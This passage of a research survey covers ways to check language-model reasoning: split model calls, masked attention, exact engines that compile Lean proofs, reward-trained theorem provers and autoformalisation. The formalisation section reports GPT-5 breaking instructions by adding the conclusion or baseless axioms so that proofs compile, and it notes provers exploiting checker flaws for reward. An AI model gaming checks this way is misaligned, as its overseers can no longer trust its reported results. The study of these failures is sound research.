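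The researchers tried this only on two scheduling datasets, where the values are easy to separate from the structure of the problem. One of the two models, Qwen3.8-27B, produced 54% more reasoning per problem, some of it about how to handle the hidden values.

### Separate calls for choosing and inferring

Some questions are hard to write as programs. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, kept the reasoning in English but split it between separate calls to language models, each with access to only part of the problem:

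1. The first model reads the question and a numbered list of statements, and chooses statements by number.
2. The second model reads only the chosen statements and writes a conclusion, which joins the list.
3. The third model decides whether this conclusion answers the question. If it does, the model picks the option closest to the conclusion without seeing the question again.

One question is what would reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The first model chooses the statements that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. In the next round, it adds a statement that more pathways usually mean less congestion. The second model concludes that more runways would reduce congestion, and the third picks the matching option.

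To test whether answers depended on this reasoning, the researchers gave the system statements from unrelated problems. On school science questions, it got 9% right with these statements and 72% with the proper ones. An ordinary model trained to write a proof and then the answer got 30% right with unrelated statements and 65% with the proper ones.

The difference was larger on logic problems from ProofWriter, where Creswell and Shanahan removed all the facts and left only the rules, so that no valid proof was possible. The split system's accuracy fell from 78% to 30%, and it usually replied that it didn't know. The ordinary model, which had learned to write a proof before every answer, fell only from 65% to 61%. Training it to write the certificate first evidently did not make its answers depend on the certificate.

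In the split system, the question can influence the conclusions only through the choice of statements. However, the first model still receives the question and could choose statements because they lead to a predetermined answer. Another model, which ranks partial proofs during the search, could do the same. The tests with wrong or missing statements would not reveal this. The second model may also draw a conclusion that doesn't follow, so the system encourages valid steps but doesn't guarantee them.

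### Limiting what a step can read

Even when a model has a complete and correct record of its work, it may use the wrong part of that record. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, studied this with formulas such as:

- A or B or C
- (not A) or (not B)
- (not A) or B or (not C)
- A or (not B) or (not C)

A search might start by making A true, and the second clause then forces B to be false. If the search next makes C true, the third clause fails, so it has to go back and make C false, which satisfies all four clauses. Whether it has to go back depends only on the current assignment, not on how the search got there.

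Phua and colleagues trained small transformers, with about 6 million parameters, on records of 5,000 searches through formulas with 50 variables. An ordinary program worked out the forced values and the broken clauses, and the record of each step contained the full current assignment. The transformer chose the next variable and value, and decided when to go back. One model could read all the earlier steps, while another had an attention mask that let each step read only the problem and itself. The table shows how many formulas each model solved with and without the earlier steps in its context.

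| Attention | Earlier steps in context | Only the problem and the current step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Masked | 28.9% | 93.4% |

The ordinary model had learned to rely on the history of the search. When the researchers gave it the same current state after two different histories, it chose the same action in only 71% of 28,420 pairs. The masked model always chose the same action, as its design guarantees. Its low score in the first column comes instead from the position of the current step, which the earlier steps push further into the text than any position in the training data.

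Other ways of weakening the link to the history failed. Models trained with random earlier steps missing, or with only the last three steps visible, solved fewer than 5% of formulas from the current state alone. The current state did contain the information needed, since a simple network given only features of that state solved 99%.

The mask makes each decision depend only on the problem and the written state, but it doesn't guarantee that the decision is correct. The masked model still missed some conflicts. The system also needs the ordinary program, because every model solved almost nothing without it.

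A developer could apply the same idea to a certificate by blocking attention from the answer's position to the question. In an ordinary transformer this would not be enough, because the activations at the certificate's positions already contain information from the question and could pass on an answer that the model had computed without writing it out. To prevent this, the developer would have to give the certificate's text to a fresh run of the model, much as Creswell and Shanahan do with their separate calls.

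### An exact engine and a proof compiler

The division of labour can be stricter for formal proofs. In *SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026), the language model picks each operation from a fixed list of about 200 and supplies the arguments, but never writes proof text. An exact calculation engine carries out the operation and returns the result, which the model uses to pick the next operation. A compiler then uses templates to turn the sequence into a Lean proof.

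Suppose the task is to prove that x² − 4x + 2y² − 4y + 9 is never negative. The model can first choose to remove the square (x − 2)², which leaves 2y² − 4y + 5. It can then remove 2(y − 1)², which leaves 3. Squares are never negative and 3 is positive, so the expression can't be negative. The engine does the subtractions, and each removed square becomes one line of the Lean proof.

The system is designed this way because a long proof fails if a single important number is wrong. A model that gets each number right 80% of the time, independently, gets 15 in a row right only about 3.5% of the time. On 218 test problems, a model with 135 million parameters produced 191 accepted proofs with the engine and the compiler. The same kind of model produced none when it had to write the proof text itself. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, with 7 billion parameters and no such tools, proved 18. The problems come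 from three narrow families that suit the list of operations. On Lean-Workbook, a public collection, an extended version of the system proved 2,132 of the 3,536 problems it could be graded on.

An earlier version proved only 117 of the 218, and in all 101 failures the first mistake was at the last step, where the model has to classify the remaining number as zero, a perfect square or something else. That version received the engine's result one step late, so it had to compute the last subtraction in its activations or guess. In 55 of the failures, it assigned its wrong choice a probability of at least 90%. Giving the model the current result raised the number proved to 191.

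The compiler uses only the model's choices and the engine's results, so every accepted proof records, in order, the operations that produced it. This ties the proof to the process that produced it more closely than Lean's kernel alone can. The proof doesn't show why the model chose each operation. The model might recognise a familiar type of problem and recall the whole sequence, or it might plan each step from the current result. The gain from showing the model the current result suggests that the result affects at least the final choice. Each problem already contains the statement to be proved, so the system has no separate answer to reach before it constructs the proof.

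### Certificates about the computation itself

A certificate can be about the model's computation instead of its answer. In a cryptographic proof of inference, a company first publishes a commitment to a model's weights, which is a short string that it can't later match to different weights. It then supplies each output with a proof that those weights produced it from the given input. A user can check the proof without seeing the weights or rerunning the model. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, so it is hard to do for large models.

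Unlike a Lean proof, a cryptographic proof of this kind rules out the possibility that another model or a person wrote the output. It doesn't show that the answer is right or explain how the model computed it. If the answer and its certificate come from separate channels, the proof covers both without revealing that the channels are separate.

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) works with real language models of up to 3 billion parameters. Its software copies each block (one layer of the transformer) and issues a certificate recording how closely the copy's outputs match the original's on a set of prompts, with hashes that identify the files used. Anyone can repeat the measurements. But the copies in these experiments use the original weights, so a close match doesn't show how the block works. The result also applies only to the prompts tested, and one GPT-2 experiment used just two.

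In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an account of how a model works to prove how accurate it is on all possible inputs. They trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models do this by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. A 63 next to three 62s therefore gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or about 53% of the attention, more than the three 62s combined.

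Running the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, proves its accuracy without requiring any understanding of the model. A shorter proof checks from the weights that attention and copying work as described. It then assumes the worst case for every part of the model that the description leaves out, and counts an input as correct only if the model would still get it right.

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations needed |
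|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Analyse attention, copying and the direct path separately | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use more of the account of how the model works | 70.2% | about 2 million |

All three proofs concern only the model's outputs. The evidence about its mechanism comes from the short proofs, which could not guarantee much accuracy if the account of that mechanism were badly wrong. The guarantees still fall well below the true accuracy because the account is incomplete, and some short proofs guarantee almost nothing.

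A similar proof for the self-proving models could help show whether the divisor and the pair have a common source. If a short proof of the models' accuracy relied on a single internal calculation for both, that calculation would have to account for most of that accuracy. But these models are more than 700 times as large as the ones that Gross and colleagues analysed, which have about 8,300 parameters in one layer and no MLPs. Gross and colleagues find that small unexplained effects are the main obstacle to extending their approach. If researchers can't work out how these effects combine, the proof has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer, and in a larger model the total soon becomes too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

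## How rewarding checked proofs changes a theorem prover's strategy

Most of the training experiments so far used small models and short problems, but companies have also trained very large models to write Lean proofs, rewarding each proof that Lean accepts. A theorem prover is given the statement to prove, so it usually has no separate answer to find. Its training can still show whether the reward changes how a model looks for a proof, and whether that change carries over to problems that don't require one.

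### Training on accepted proofs

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a prover with 671 billion parameters. Training begins with expert iteration, in which the current model attempts theorems it hasn't yet proved, Lean checks the attempts, and the accepted proofs are added to the training data for the next version. Later, in each round of reinforcement learning, the model writes 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems, and each proof receives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not.

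The training method compares attempts at the same theorem. If r is the reward for one attempt, then

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that theorem. If Lean accepts 8 of the 32, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted proof has an advantage of about 1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of accepted proofs more likely and those of rejected proofs less likely. If Lean accepts all 32 or none, there is no difference to learn from, so Ren and colleagues chose theorems that were hard for the model but within its reach.

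The reward for a checked proof is the same whether the proof is elegant or clumsy. It favours the kinds of proof that the model can complete most often. Provers sometimes earn the reward without a real proof by exploiting flaws in the checker.

### Provers at the end of 2026

PutnamBench is a collection of problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, written in Lean. In 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 of 658. *h1* (2026) cites a January 2026 announcement that a prover called Aleph had solved the benchmark, and *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems reported by September to have solved all 672 problems in the benchmark's current version.

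Provers have also solved open problems. The agent in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026) resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic agent that only alternates between writing a proof and checking it in Lean solved the same Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest ones.

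Mathematicians no longer need a specialised prover for much of this work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier AI model can verify their own papers. According to Xena, about 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code. But most of the research on provers' strategies concerns much weaker models from 2025.

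### The claim about shallow tactics

In 2025, general models were far better at informal proofs than provers were at formal ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve over 80% of a set of Putnam problems in ordinary mathematical language, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could formally prove fewer than 8%. In *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2025) blamed the reward, arguing that a model rewarded only for accepted proofs learns to split a theorem into trivial pieces and hand each piece to an automatic tactic, instead of looking for the idea that would make the theorem easy. Provers have since closed the gap on PutnamBench, but the reward could still teach them this strategy.

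One of their examples is a proof by Kimina-Prover, another model trained for Lean. The product of three consecutive positive whole numbers is 8 times their sum, and the model has to prove that their squares add up to 77. If the smallest number is a, then

a(a + 1)(a + 2) = 8(3a + 3) = 24(a + 1).

A person would probably divide both sides by a + 1, which leaves a(a + 2) = 24 and therefore a = 4. Kimina's proof goes like this:

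1. It states that a = 4.
2. To prove this, it first shows that a is at most 6, using an automatic tactic for inequalities called nlinarith.
3. It splits the problem into the six remaining cases and has omega, an automatic tactic for whole-number arithmetic, settle each one. For a = 3, for example, the product is 60 but 8 times the sum is 96, so this case is impossible.
4. It uses omega again to get the other two numbers, 5 and 6, and has Lean calculate 16 + 25 + 36 = 77.

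Liang and colleagues call the 4 a lucky guess. The proof is still complete because it rules out every other value. The Lean code doesn't show where the 4 came from. Kimina reasons in writing before it gives a proof, so it could have solved the equation there, or worked backwards from the 77 in the statement by looking for three consecutive squares with that sum.

Their other main example is a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which asks for all functions f on the whole numbers such that f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for every a and b. In one attempt, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 substituted dozens of values into the equation and told automatic tactics to combine the results. In another, it asserted the formula f(x) = 2x + f(0) without establishing why f should be linear. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, planned a proof through three intermediate results:

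- f(f(x)) = 2f(x) + f(0), from setting a = 0
- f(2x) = 2f(x) − f(0), from setting b = 0 and using the line above
- f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) − f(0), from the original equation and the two lines above

The last result means that f(x) = cx + f(0) for some constant c. Substituting this into the first result leaves only c = 0 and c = 2.

The provers in these examples rely heavily on automatic tactics, and Kimina's developers acknowledge that their model overuses them. But the examples don't show that the reward caused this. People use omega for routine arithmetic too, so a model could pick up the habit from existing Lean code before it receives any reward. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare the same model's proofs before and after reinforcement learning. For the olympiad problem, Liang and colleagues sampled only three attempts from the trained prover.

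The effect of the reward should also depend on the training theorems. Brute force gets no reward on theorems it can't prove. If the training set includes such theorems, and the model occasionally proves one by finding the right idea, the same reward will strengthen that approach.

### One model to plan and another to prove

Liang and colleagues proposed dividing the work between models, much as a solver and a translator divide it in prover-verifier games. Their system has three stages:

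1. Gemini 2.5 Pro plans a proof and writes the statements of useful lemmas in Lean, without proving them.
2. A smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 7 billion parameters, tries to prove each lemma up to 128 times. The system discards the lemmas that it can't prove.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro or OpenAI's o3 proves the theorem with the help of the remaining lemmas.

The system solved five problems from a set of 2000–2024 IMO problems on which no open-source prover had reported any success. But it used powerful general models for both the plan and the final proof, so its success doesn't show that the Lean reward damaged the prover's ability to plan. A fairer test would use DeepSeek-V3 as the planner, because it shares a base model with the large DeepSeek prover but didn't receive the prover's training. In the remaining problems, the main obstacle was proving the lemmas, not planning. The system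 solved considerably more problems when the researchers supplied the hardest lemmas.

The researchers had first used the DeepSeek prover for the last stage as well. It tended to ignore the lemmas and start from scratch, even though they had been chosen to make the proof easier. Liang and colleagues suspect that training had taught it to write self-contained proofs. This is better evidence of a fixed strategy than the heavy use of omega, but again there is no comparison with the model before training.

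### Informal reasoning alongside the proof

Other developers kept informal reasoning and formal proof in one model. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system from the company Harmonic that formally proved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. At each step of its proof search, the model reasons in a hidden chain of thought and then writes Lean tactics with comments in English. At later steps it can't see that reasoning, but the comments let it pass ideas forward. Training developed the hidden reasoning, tactics and comments together.

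Harmonic enforced the comments early in training. Later, the model kept writing them almost everywhere with only the reinforcement signal to encourage it, which Harmonic takes to confirm that they improve the search. However, training on successful proofs also reinforces the comments in them, so the model could keep writing comments that don't help, as long as they do little harm. Researchers could test this by deleting the comments, or replacing them with comments from other proofs, and measuring how many theorems the model still proves.

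The evidence for the hidden reasoning is somewhat better. To judge when thinking matters for a particular goal, Harmonic varies how much the model can think before a step, and it trains only on the reasoning that turns out to be useful. This is closer to a causal test, although longer text also gives a model more computation, regardless of its content.

Harmonic also addressed trivial proofs more directly, by training the model only on proofs that passed measures of nontriviality. An automated judge removed formal proofs that did not match the informal proof, where the data included one. A developer can therefore discourage shallow proofs by changing what counts as success, without splitting the model in two.

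To tie the reasoning to the proof, Kimina's developers required the Lean snippets in the model's reasoning to cover at least 60% of the final Lean code (*Kimina-Prover Preview*, 2025). Much of the proof therefore appears in the reasoning first, but the English around the snippets could still be irrelevant. Ren and colleagues report that the developers made Kimina's training examples by collecting complete proofs and having general models write reasoning that would lead up to them. But Kimina writes its reasoning before the proof, so the proof can depend on it. One could test whether it does by changing a snippet in the reasoning to a different valid step and seeing whether the final proof changes too.

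DeepSeek-Prover-V2 plans a proof before writing it, but during reinforcement learning the structure of its proofs often diverged from its plans. Ren and colleagues had first trained it on several hundred examples in which DeepSeek-V3 planned a proof in English and listed the lemmas, and a smaller prover filled in the details. Rewarding a prover only for accepted proofs evidently doesn't make it follow the reasoning it has just written. Early in training, they added a penalty for proofs that left out planned lemmas. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps, which suggests that the plans contained something useful that the model had not been using fully.

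The model can also write a proof without reasoning first. The table compares the two modes on the 244 test theorems of miniF2F, a collection based largely on school competitions and olympiads.

| Attempts per theorem | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| 8,192 | 78.3% | 88.9% |

The benefit of reasoning is small for a single attempt and much larger for 32, so reasoning may help mainly by making the attempts more varied. The comparison can't isolate what reasoning contributes, because outputs with reasoning are about nine times as long and the two modes had different training. Even in the mode without reasoning, the model often adds short English comments to its Lean code.

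### Steering provers towards informal reasoning

Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, also changed a prover's activations to see whether informal reasoning affects its proofs. They used pairs of prompts that asked for the same proof step, one with English reasoning and one without. From 10,000 sampled pairs, they kept about 7,400 in which the model gave valid but different steps for the two prompts. They added the difference in average activations between the two sets of prompts as a steering vector in late layers while the model wrote proofs. The vector therefore points towards reasoning in English, and any effect on the choice of tactics is indirect.

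| Prover | miniF2F, normal | miniF2F, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| InternLM2-7B | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 48.2% | 66.4% |

The last gain may come largely from how the theorems were counted. The 66.4% is 162 of the 244 theorems. A breakdown by proof length adds up to 128 theorems proved without steering, 128 with steering, and a "total" of 162. If the total includes every theorem proved under either condition, steering gained 34 theorems and lost 34 others. Running any prover a second time would also add some theorems to the total. Kirtania and Iyer compared their vector with random ones and concluded that its direction matters, but a fair test would also require giving the unsteered model the same number of extra attempts. On PutnamBench, steering raised the best model's score from 6 to 7 of 657.

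Steered models occasionally wrote a successful proof alongside incorrect informal reasoning. Such a proof can't simply be a translation of that reasoning. The model may have had another source for its tactics, or used only the correct part of the reasoning.

### Removing the familiar names

If a prover works mainly by recalling familiar proofs, it should do worse when the usual names are changed. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested this with the Natural Number Game, a set of 68 Lean exercises that build up arithmetic from basic axioms. Li replaced the names of the operations, axioms and theorems with increasingly random strings. Models also had to use basic tactics, such as rewriting an expression or arguing by induction, instead of high-level automatic ones.

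Renaming significantly reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-Prover-V2. All five took longer to respond. This is some evidence that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs don't depend on familiar names, but there are several reasons for caution:

- GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are general reasoning models, so this robustness need not come from a reward for Lean proofs.
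- The absence of a significant fall, over five runs of 68 theorems, doesn't establish that there was none.
- The renamed system has the same structure as ordinary arithmetic. No model mentioned recognising it, but a model could recognise it silently.
- Random strings usually take more tokens to write than words do, which could explain some of the delay.

The experiment also can't show what the Lean reward changed, because it did not include DeepSeek-Prover-V2's base model.

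### Rewarding each tactic

Lean locates the errors in a failed proof, so developers can reward individual steps as well as whole proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) does this with provers that write Lean code and no English reasoning. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones score −0.1. Training lowers each score by the share of attempts that Lean accepted, then adds the result to the whole-proof advantage at the tactic's first token, usually its name.

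The table shows the results for one prover, STP-Lean, with 64 attempts per theorem. ProofNet is a collection of theorems from university textbooks.

| Reward | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole proof | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Each tactic | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

Adding the tactic reward to the whole-proof reward improved the miniF2F score by 1.3 points, or about three theorems, and made no difference on ProofNet. If Lean accepts a quarter of the attempts at a theorem, the whole-proof reward contributes about −0.58 for each step in a rejected proof. The tactic reward adds −0.30 for a step before the error and −0.35 for the faulty step, so training discourages the sound steps almost as much as the faulty one. When Kim and Yun gave both kinds of step the same penalty, the model still reached 58.7% on miniF2F.

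The position of the reward mattered about as much as its size. When the researchers spread the reward over all the tokens in a tactic, the score was 57.8%. They think rewarding the first token works best because the choice of tactic determines what comes next.

One of Kim and Yun's examples goes against the concern about shallow tactics. On a 1960 IMO problem, the original model tried to prove x < 45/8 directly with nlinarith and failed. The model trained with both rewards first used earlier results and intermediate lemmas, then applied nlinarith successfully. Kim and Yun present this as an illustration, not as proof of how the reward works.

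Even the time allowed for checking may affect a prover's strategy. Kim and Yun tried limits of 5 to 30 seconds per proof. Five seconds was too short, but 10 or 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30. Kim and Yun suggest that rejecting slow proofs pushed the model towards shorter ones. If so, a model can learn to prefer proofs that Lean checks quickly over slower ones that are just as correct.

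### Feedback without training

A checker can change a prover's behaviour even when the weights stay the same. *What Helps Agentic Lean Provers?* (Ammanamanchi, ICML 2026) tested Gemini models on 100 Lean tasks and varied the help available. A model that could read the compiler's error messages solved 5 to 8 tasks across four runs, while a single attempt solved none. Eight independent attempts without feedback solved 3, which is a fairer comparison and makes the benefit look much smaller.

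Extra tools for searching Lean's library mainly changed what the model looked up and cited, which tasks it solved, and whether it ever submitted a proof. They did not reliably lead to more proofs. In many failed runs, the model kept investigating instead of turning what it had found into a proof. In these experiments, the model reads the error messages, so they can directly change its next attempt.

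### Does formal training change ordinary problem solving?

If the reward changes how a model solves problems in general, the change should also appear when the model works in English. Liang and colleagues tested this by comparing a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model its developers started from. Both models answered problems from MATH, a large set of competition problems, and AIME, an American competition for strong school students, without writing Lean proofs. When a model had several attempts at a problem, one right answer counted as solving it.

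| Test | Before formal training | After formal training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1 attempt | 83.6% | 78.7% |
| AIME 2024, 1 attempt | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| AIME 2024, 8 attempts | 43.3% | 32.0% |
| AIME 2024, 16 attempts | 46.7% | 40.9% |

The prover did worse on every measure. The AIME figures come from only 30 problems, and the difference for a single attempt is less than two problems, but performance on MATH also fell.

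Liang and colleagues attribute the loss to rewarding accepted proofs, but the 7-billion-parameter Kimina did not learn from that reward directly. Its developers trained it to imitate a larger Kimina model that had learned from it. The smaller model may have learned habits that the reward produced in the larger one, or it may have lost some of its earlier skill because it trained on so much Lean, as often happens when a model trains on a narrow kind of text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was also tuned to answer questions like these, while the prover needed suitable prompting to answer them in English.

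Accuracy can also fall without a change of method, as in Charton's divisor experiments. To test for a change of method, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same problems for the same length of time, rewarding one for accepted Lean proofs and the other for right answers in English. They could then give both copies new problems in English and compare their solutions as well as their scores.

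The problem about three consecutive numbers would suit this comparison. If the copy trained on proofs more often bounded a and checked the cases, while the other copy divided by a + 1, the reward would have changed how the model approaches ordinary problems. If both copies used the same methods in English, and the proof-trained copy checked cases only when asked for Lean, the formal strategy would look more like a separate skill. Researchers would still need to edit the written solutions, or intervene on the activations, to establish that either copy got its answer by the method it wrote down.

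## Valid formal proofs that do not match the reasoning

The theorem provers in these experiments received each theorem already written in Lean. When a problem is in English, a model must first translate it into formal statements, a step called autoformalisation, and then prove them. Lean checks only the proof, so a bad translation can lead to a valid proof of a different problem.

Suppose a problem says that the cat is blue and that anyone blue is nice, and asks whether the cat is nice. A model can write the two premises as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and the question as a theorem:

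- axiom T1 : Blue Cat
- axiom R1 : ∀ x, Blue x → Nice x
- theorem goal : Nice Cat := R1 Cat T1

If the model added a third axiom, "h : Nice Cat", it could prove the theorem by writing just "h", and Lean would accept that too. Many papers call a translation that keeps the original meaning "faithful", but this report uses the word *accurate*.

Inaccurate translations are common even in the collections that researchers use to test provers. *Ground False* reports an audit of 367 formal statements from ProofNet, of which 104 were false and another 100 did not match the original mathematics. *ProofGate* reports that all 635 proofs it checked from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover passed at the level of Lean's kernel, but a text-similarity score flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's items from the miniF2F test set as misaligned. Such mismatches probably come from the benchmark, because provers receive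 these theorems already formalized.

### Whether models exploit the gap

A model that both translates a problem into formal language and writes the proof could cheat by choosing a translation that is easy to prove. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tests GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this. It defines gaming as any translation error that lets a proof compile when it would not have compiled with an accurate translation, whether or not the model intended the error.

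The 303 logic problems came from two collections, FOLIO and Multi-LogiEval. Each problem gives premises in English and a conclusion, and the model must say whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The model translates the problem into code with no library of definitions to constrain it, so it has to invent its own predicates, like Blue and Nice. It then tries to prove the conclusion or its negation, with up to three attempts if the code doesn't compile.

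At first, the model did both jobs in one pass, under three sets of instructions:

- In the baseline, the model could give any answer.
- In the directed version, it had to prove that the conclusion was true and, in a separate run, that it was false. It could also report failure.
- The nudged version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the example of reporting failure.

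Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled. In the baseline, the models answered "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases, and their true or false answers were right 94% to 98% of the time. When told to prove the wrong answer, they mostly reported failure.

Kim and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge the translations behind 124 wrong answers, and it rated 95 as accurate. If a translation is accurate and Lean accepts the proof, the answer should be right, so in those 95 cases either the dataset's label or wording was at fault, or the judge missed an error. The hint may have encouraged some gaming, since the judge found inaccurate translations behind 17 of 49 wrong answers in the version with the hint and 12 of 75 in the other two.

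One test that needs no judge is to check whether a model proves the same conclusion both true and false. If it does, the two translations must differ or the premises must contradict each other. On FOLIO, this happened with 7 to 11 problems, depending on the model and instructions. Most of these problems were faulty. In one, James works in the lab according to one premise and doesn't according to the next. After Kim and colleagues removed the faulty problems, 0 to 4 remained. They found no evidence of systematic gaming when the model translated the problem and wrote the proof in a single pass.

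### Separating the translation from the proof

In a second design, the model first translated the English problem into axioms and a theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. A separate call then received the translation and the English problem, with instructions to fill in the proof and change nothing else.

GPT-5 broke this rule by adding axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues excluded two runs with faulty problems and had the judge sort the rest.

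| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge that the premises don't state | 17 |
| A claim with no basis in the premises or common knowledge | 13 |
| A claim that makes the axioms contradictory | 12 |
| Another inaccurate axiom | 2 |
| An axiom that the judge considered accurate | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly as a last resort. On problems where it added an axiom in only some runs, those runs took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the others. A script can find added axioms by comparing the two versions of the code.

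DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two runs. Its errors were in the original translation, so comparing versions of the axioms does not reveal them. In one FOLIO problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the task is to determine whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule that connects winning in a place with winning at the event held there. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, although its reasoning included a remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial. The resulting proof had one step, and the answer, "true", was correct.

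GPT-5 translated the same premise accurately, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean accepted the result, but GPT-5 still answered "uncertain", so having a proof that compiled did not by itself determine the answer. GPT-5 wrote the answer after the code, so the added axiom may have led it to discount the proof. In that case the answer did depend on the certificate, but Lean's result would not show how.

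Splitting the work between two calls, as many solver pipelines do, did not make the answers more reliable. True-or-false answers were right only 70% to 91% of the time, perhaps partly because the second call could not repair a bad translation from the first. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction could also have encouraged the added axioms.

### Reasoning that ends in a different answer

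In another FOLIO problem, the conclusion concerned "a design by Max". DeepSeek-R1, working in a single pass, translated this into Lean with the predicate "Adores", which changed the meaning to a design that Max adores. It mentioned this interpretation in its reasoning and concluded there that the answer was uncertain, but it then submitted "true". The correct answer was "false".

The conclusion in the reasoning evidently didn't determine the submitted answer. The model may have taken "true" from its Lean code, or from a computation it never wrote down. One could test the first explanation by replacing "Adores" with "Designed" in the code, repairing the proof to fit, and seeing whether the answer changes.

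The judge also missed the change from designing to adoring. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found 6 in which it had missed an error, and others in which it had wrongly flagged a logically equivalent formula. A bad translation can also produce a correct answer, as with the Olympic medals. The study could therefore have missed systematic gaming that produces correct answers or that a judge can't detect.

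### Following Euclid's argument

Even an accurate statement can be proved in more than one way. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with Euclid's proof that a triangle with equal angles at B and C has equal sides AB and AC. Euclid supposes that AB is longer than AC. He marks a point D on AB so that DB equals AC, then joins D to C. Triangles DBC and ACB now have two pairs of equal sides with equal angles between them, so they are equal by an earlier proposition. But DBC is only part of ACB, so they cannot be equal.

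Their three Lean proofs treat this argument differently:

- One places a flipped copy of the triangle on the original, with B and C exchanged, which gives AB = AC immediately. The point D never appears.
- One, from an earlier project called LeanEuclid, follows the argument in part. It argues by contradiction, but proves the cases of a longer AB and a longer AC separately. Some of Euclid's sentences have no counterpart, and an automatic tactic handles several steps at once, possibly by another route.
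- One gives each of Euclid's assertions its own formal step. It also proves the symmetry that allows him to assume, without loss of generality, that AB is the longer side.

All three are valid. Mao and colleagues' system, Pistis, produces line-by-line proofs. It divides the English proof into segments and applies five conditions to determine whether the arguments match.

| Condition | Who or what checks it |
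|---|---|
| The segments, in order, make up the whole English proof | A script |
| Each segment makes one assertion, with its assumptions identified | A human expert |
| The formal versions of the assertions and assumptions are accurate | A human expert |
| The formal steps follow the order of the segments | A script |
| Any proposition that a segment cites appears before its formal step | A script |

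Lean separately checks that the proof is valid. Mao and colleagues call the five conditions necessary but not sufficient, and argue that a perfect match is impossible because a formal proof has to fill gaps in the original. The citation condition requires only that the cited proposition appear earlier, so a step could satisfy it without depending on that proposition.

Pistis was applied, using Claude Opus 4.8, to 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. For 30 propositions, fourteen reviewers rated how well the proofs from Pistis and LeanEuclid followed the textbook, without knowing which system had produced each proof. Pistis averaged 4.52 out of 5, and LeanEuclid averaged 3.68. In a separate test on 15 propositions, Pistis completed all 15, while the same model without Pistis's instructions and scripts completed 6 within the 12-hour limit.

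A system that has to follow the text can get stuck on the text's mistakes, whereas an unrestricted proof search may avoid them. Pistis's proofs contain 311 assumptions that Euclid's sentences rely on, and automatic tactics failed to derive 33 of them from what came before. Mao and colleagues also found 2 wrong citations and 17 other gaps. One citation error comes from the modern edition, which cites the proposition for halving an angle where Euclid halves a line. Elsewhere, in a proposition about two crossing lines in a circle, Euclid covers the cases where both lines or neither pass through the centre, but omits the case where only one does.

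Pistis can also refute an argument. An AI-written proof about triangles with two equal sides included the claim that a certain angle was a right angle, and Pistis proved in Lean that it was not. The argument therefore fails, even though the proposition it was meant to prove is true.

### Silent correction

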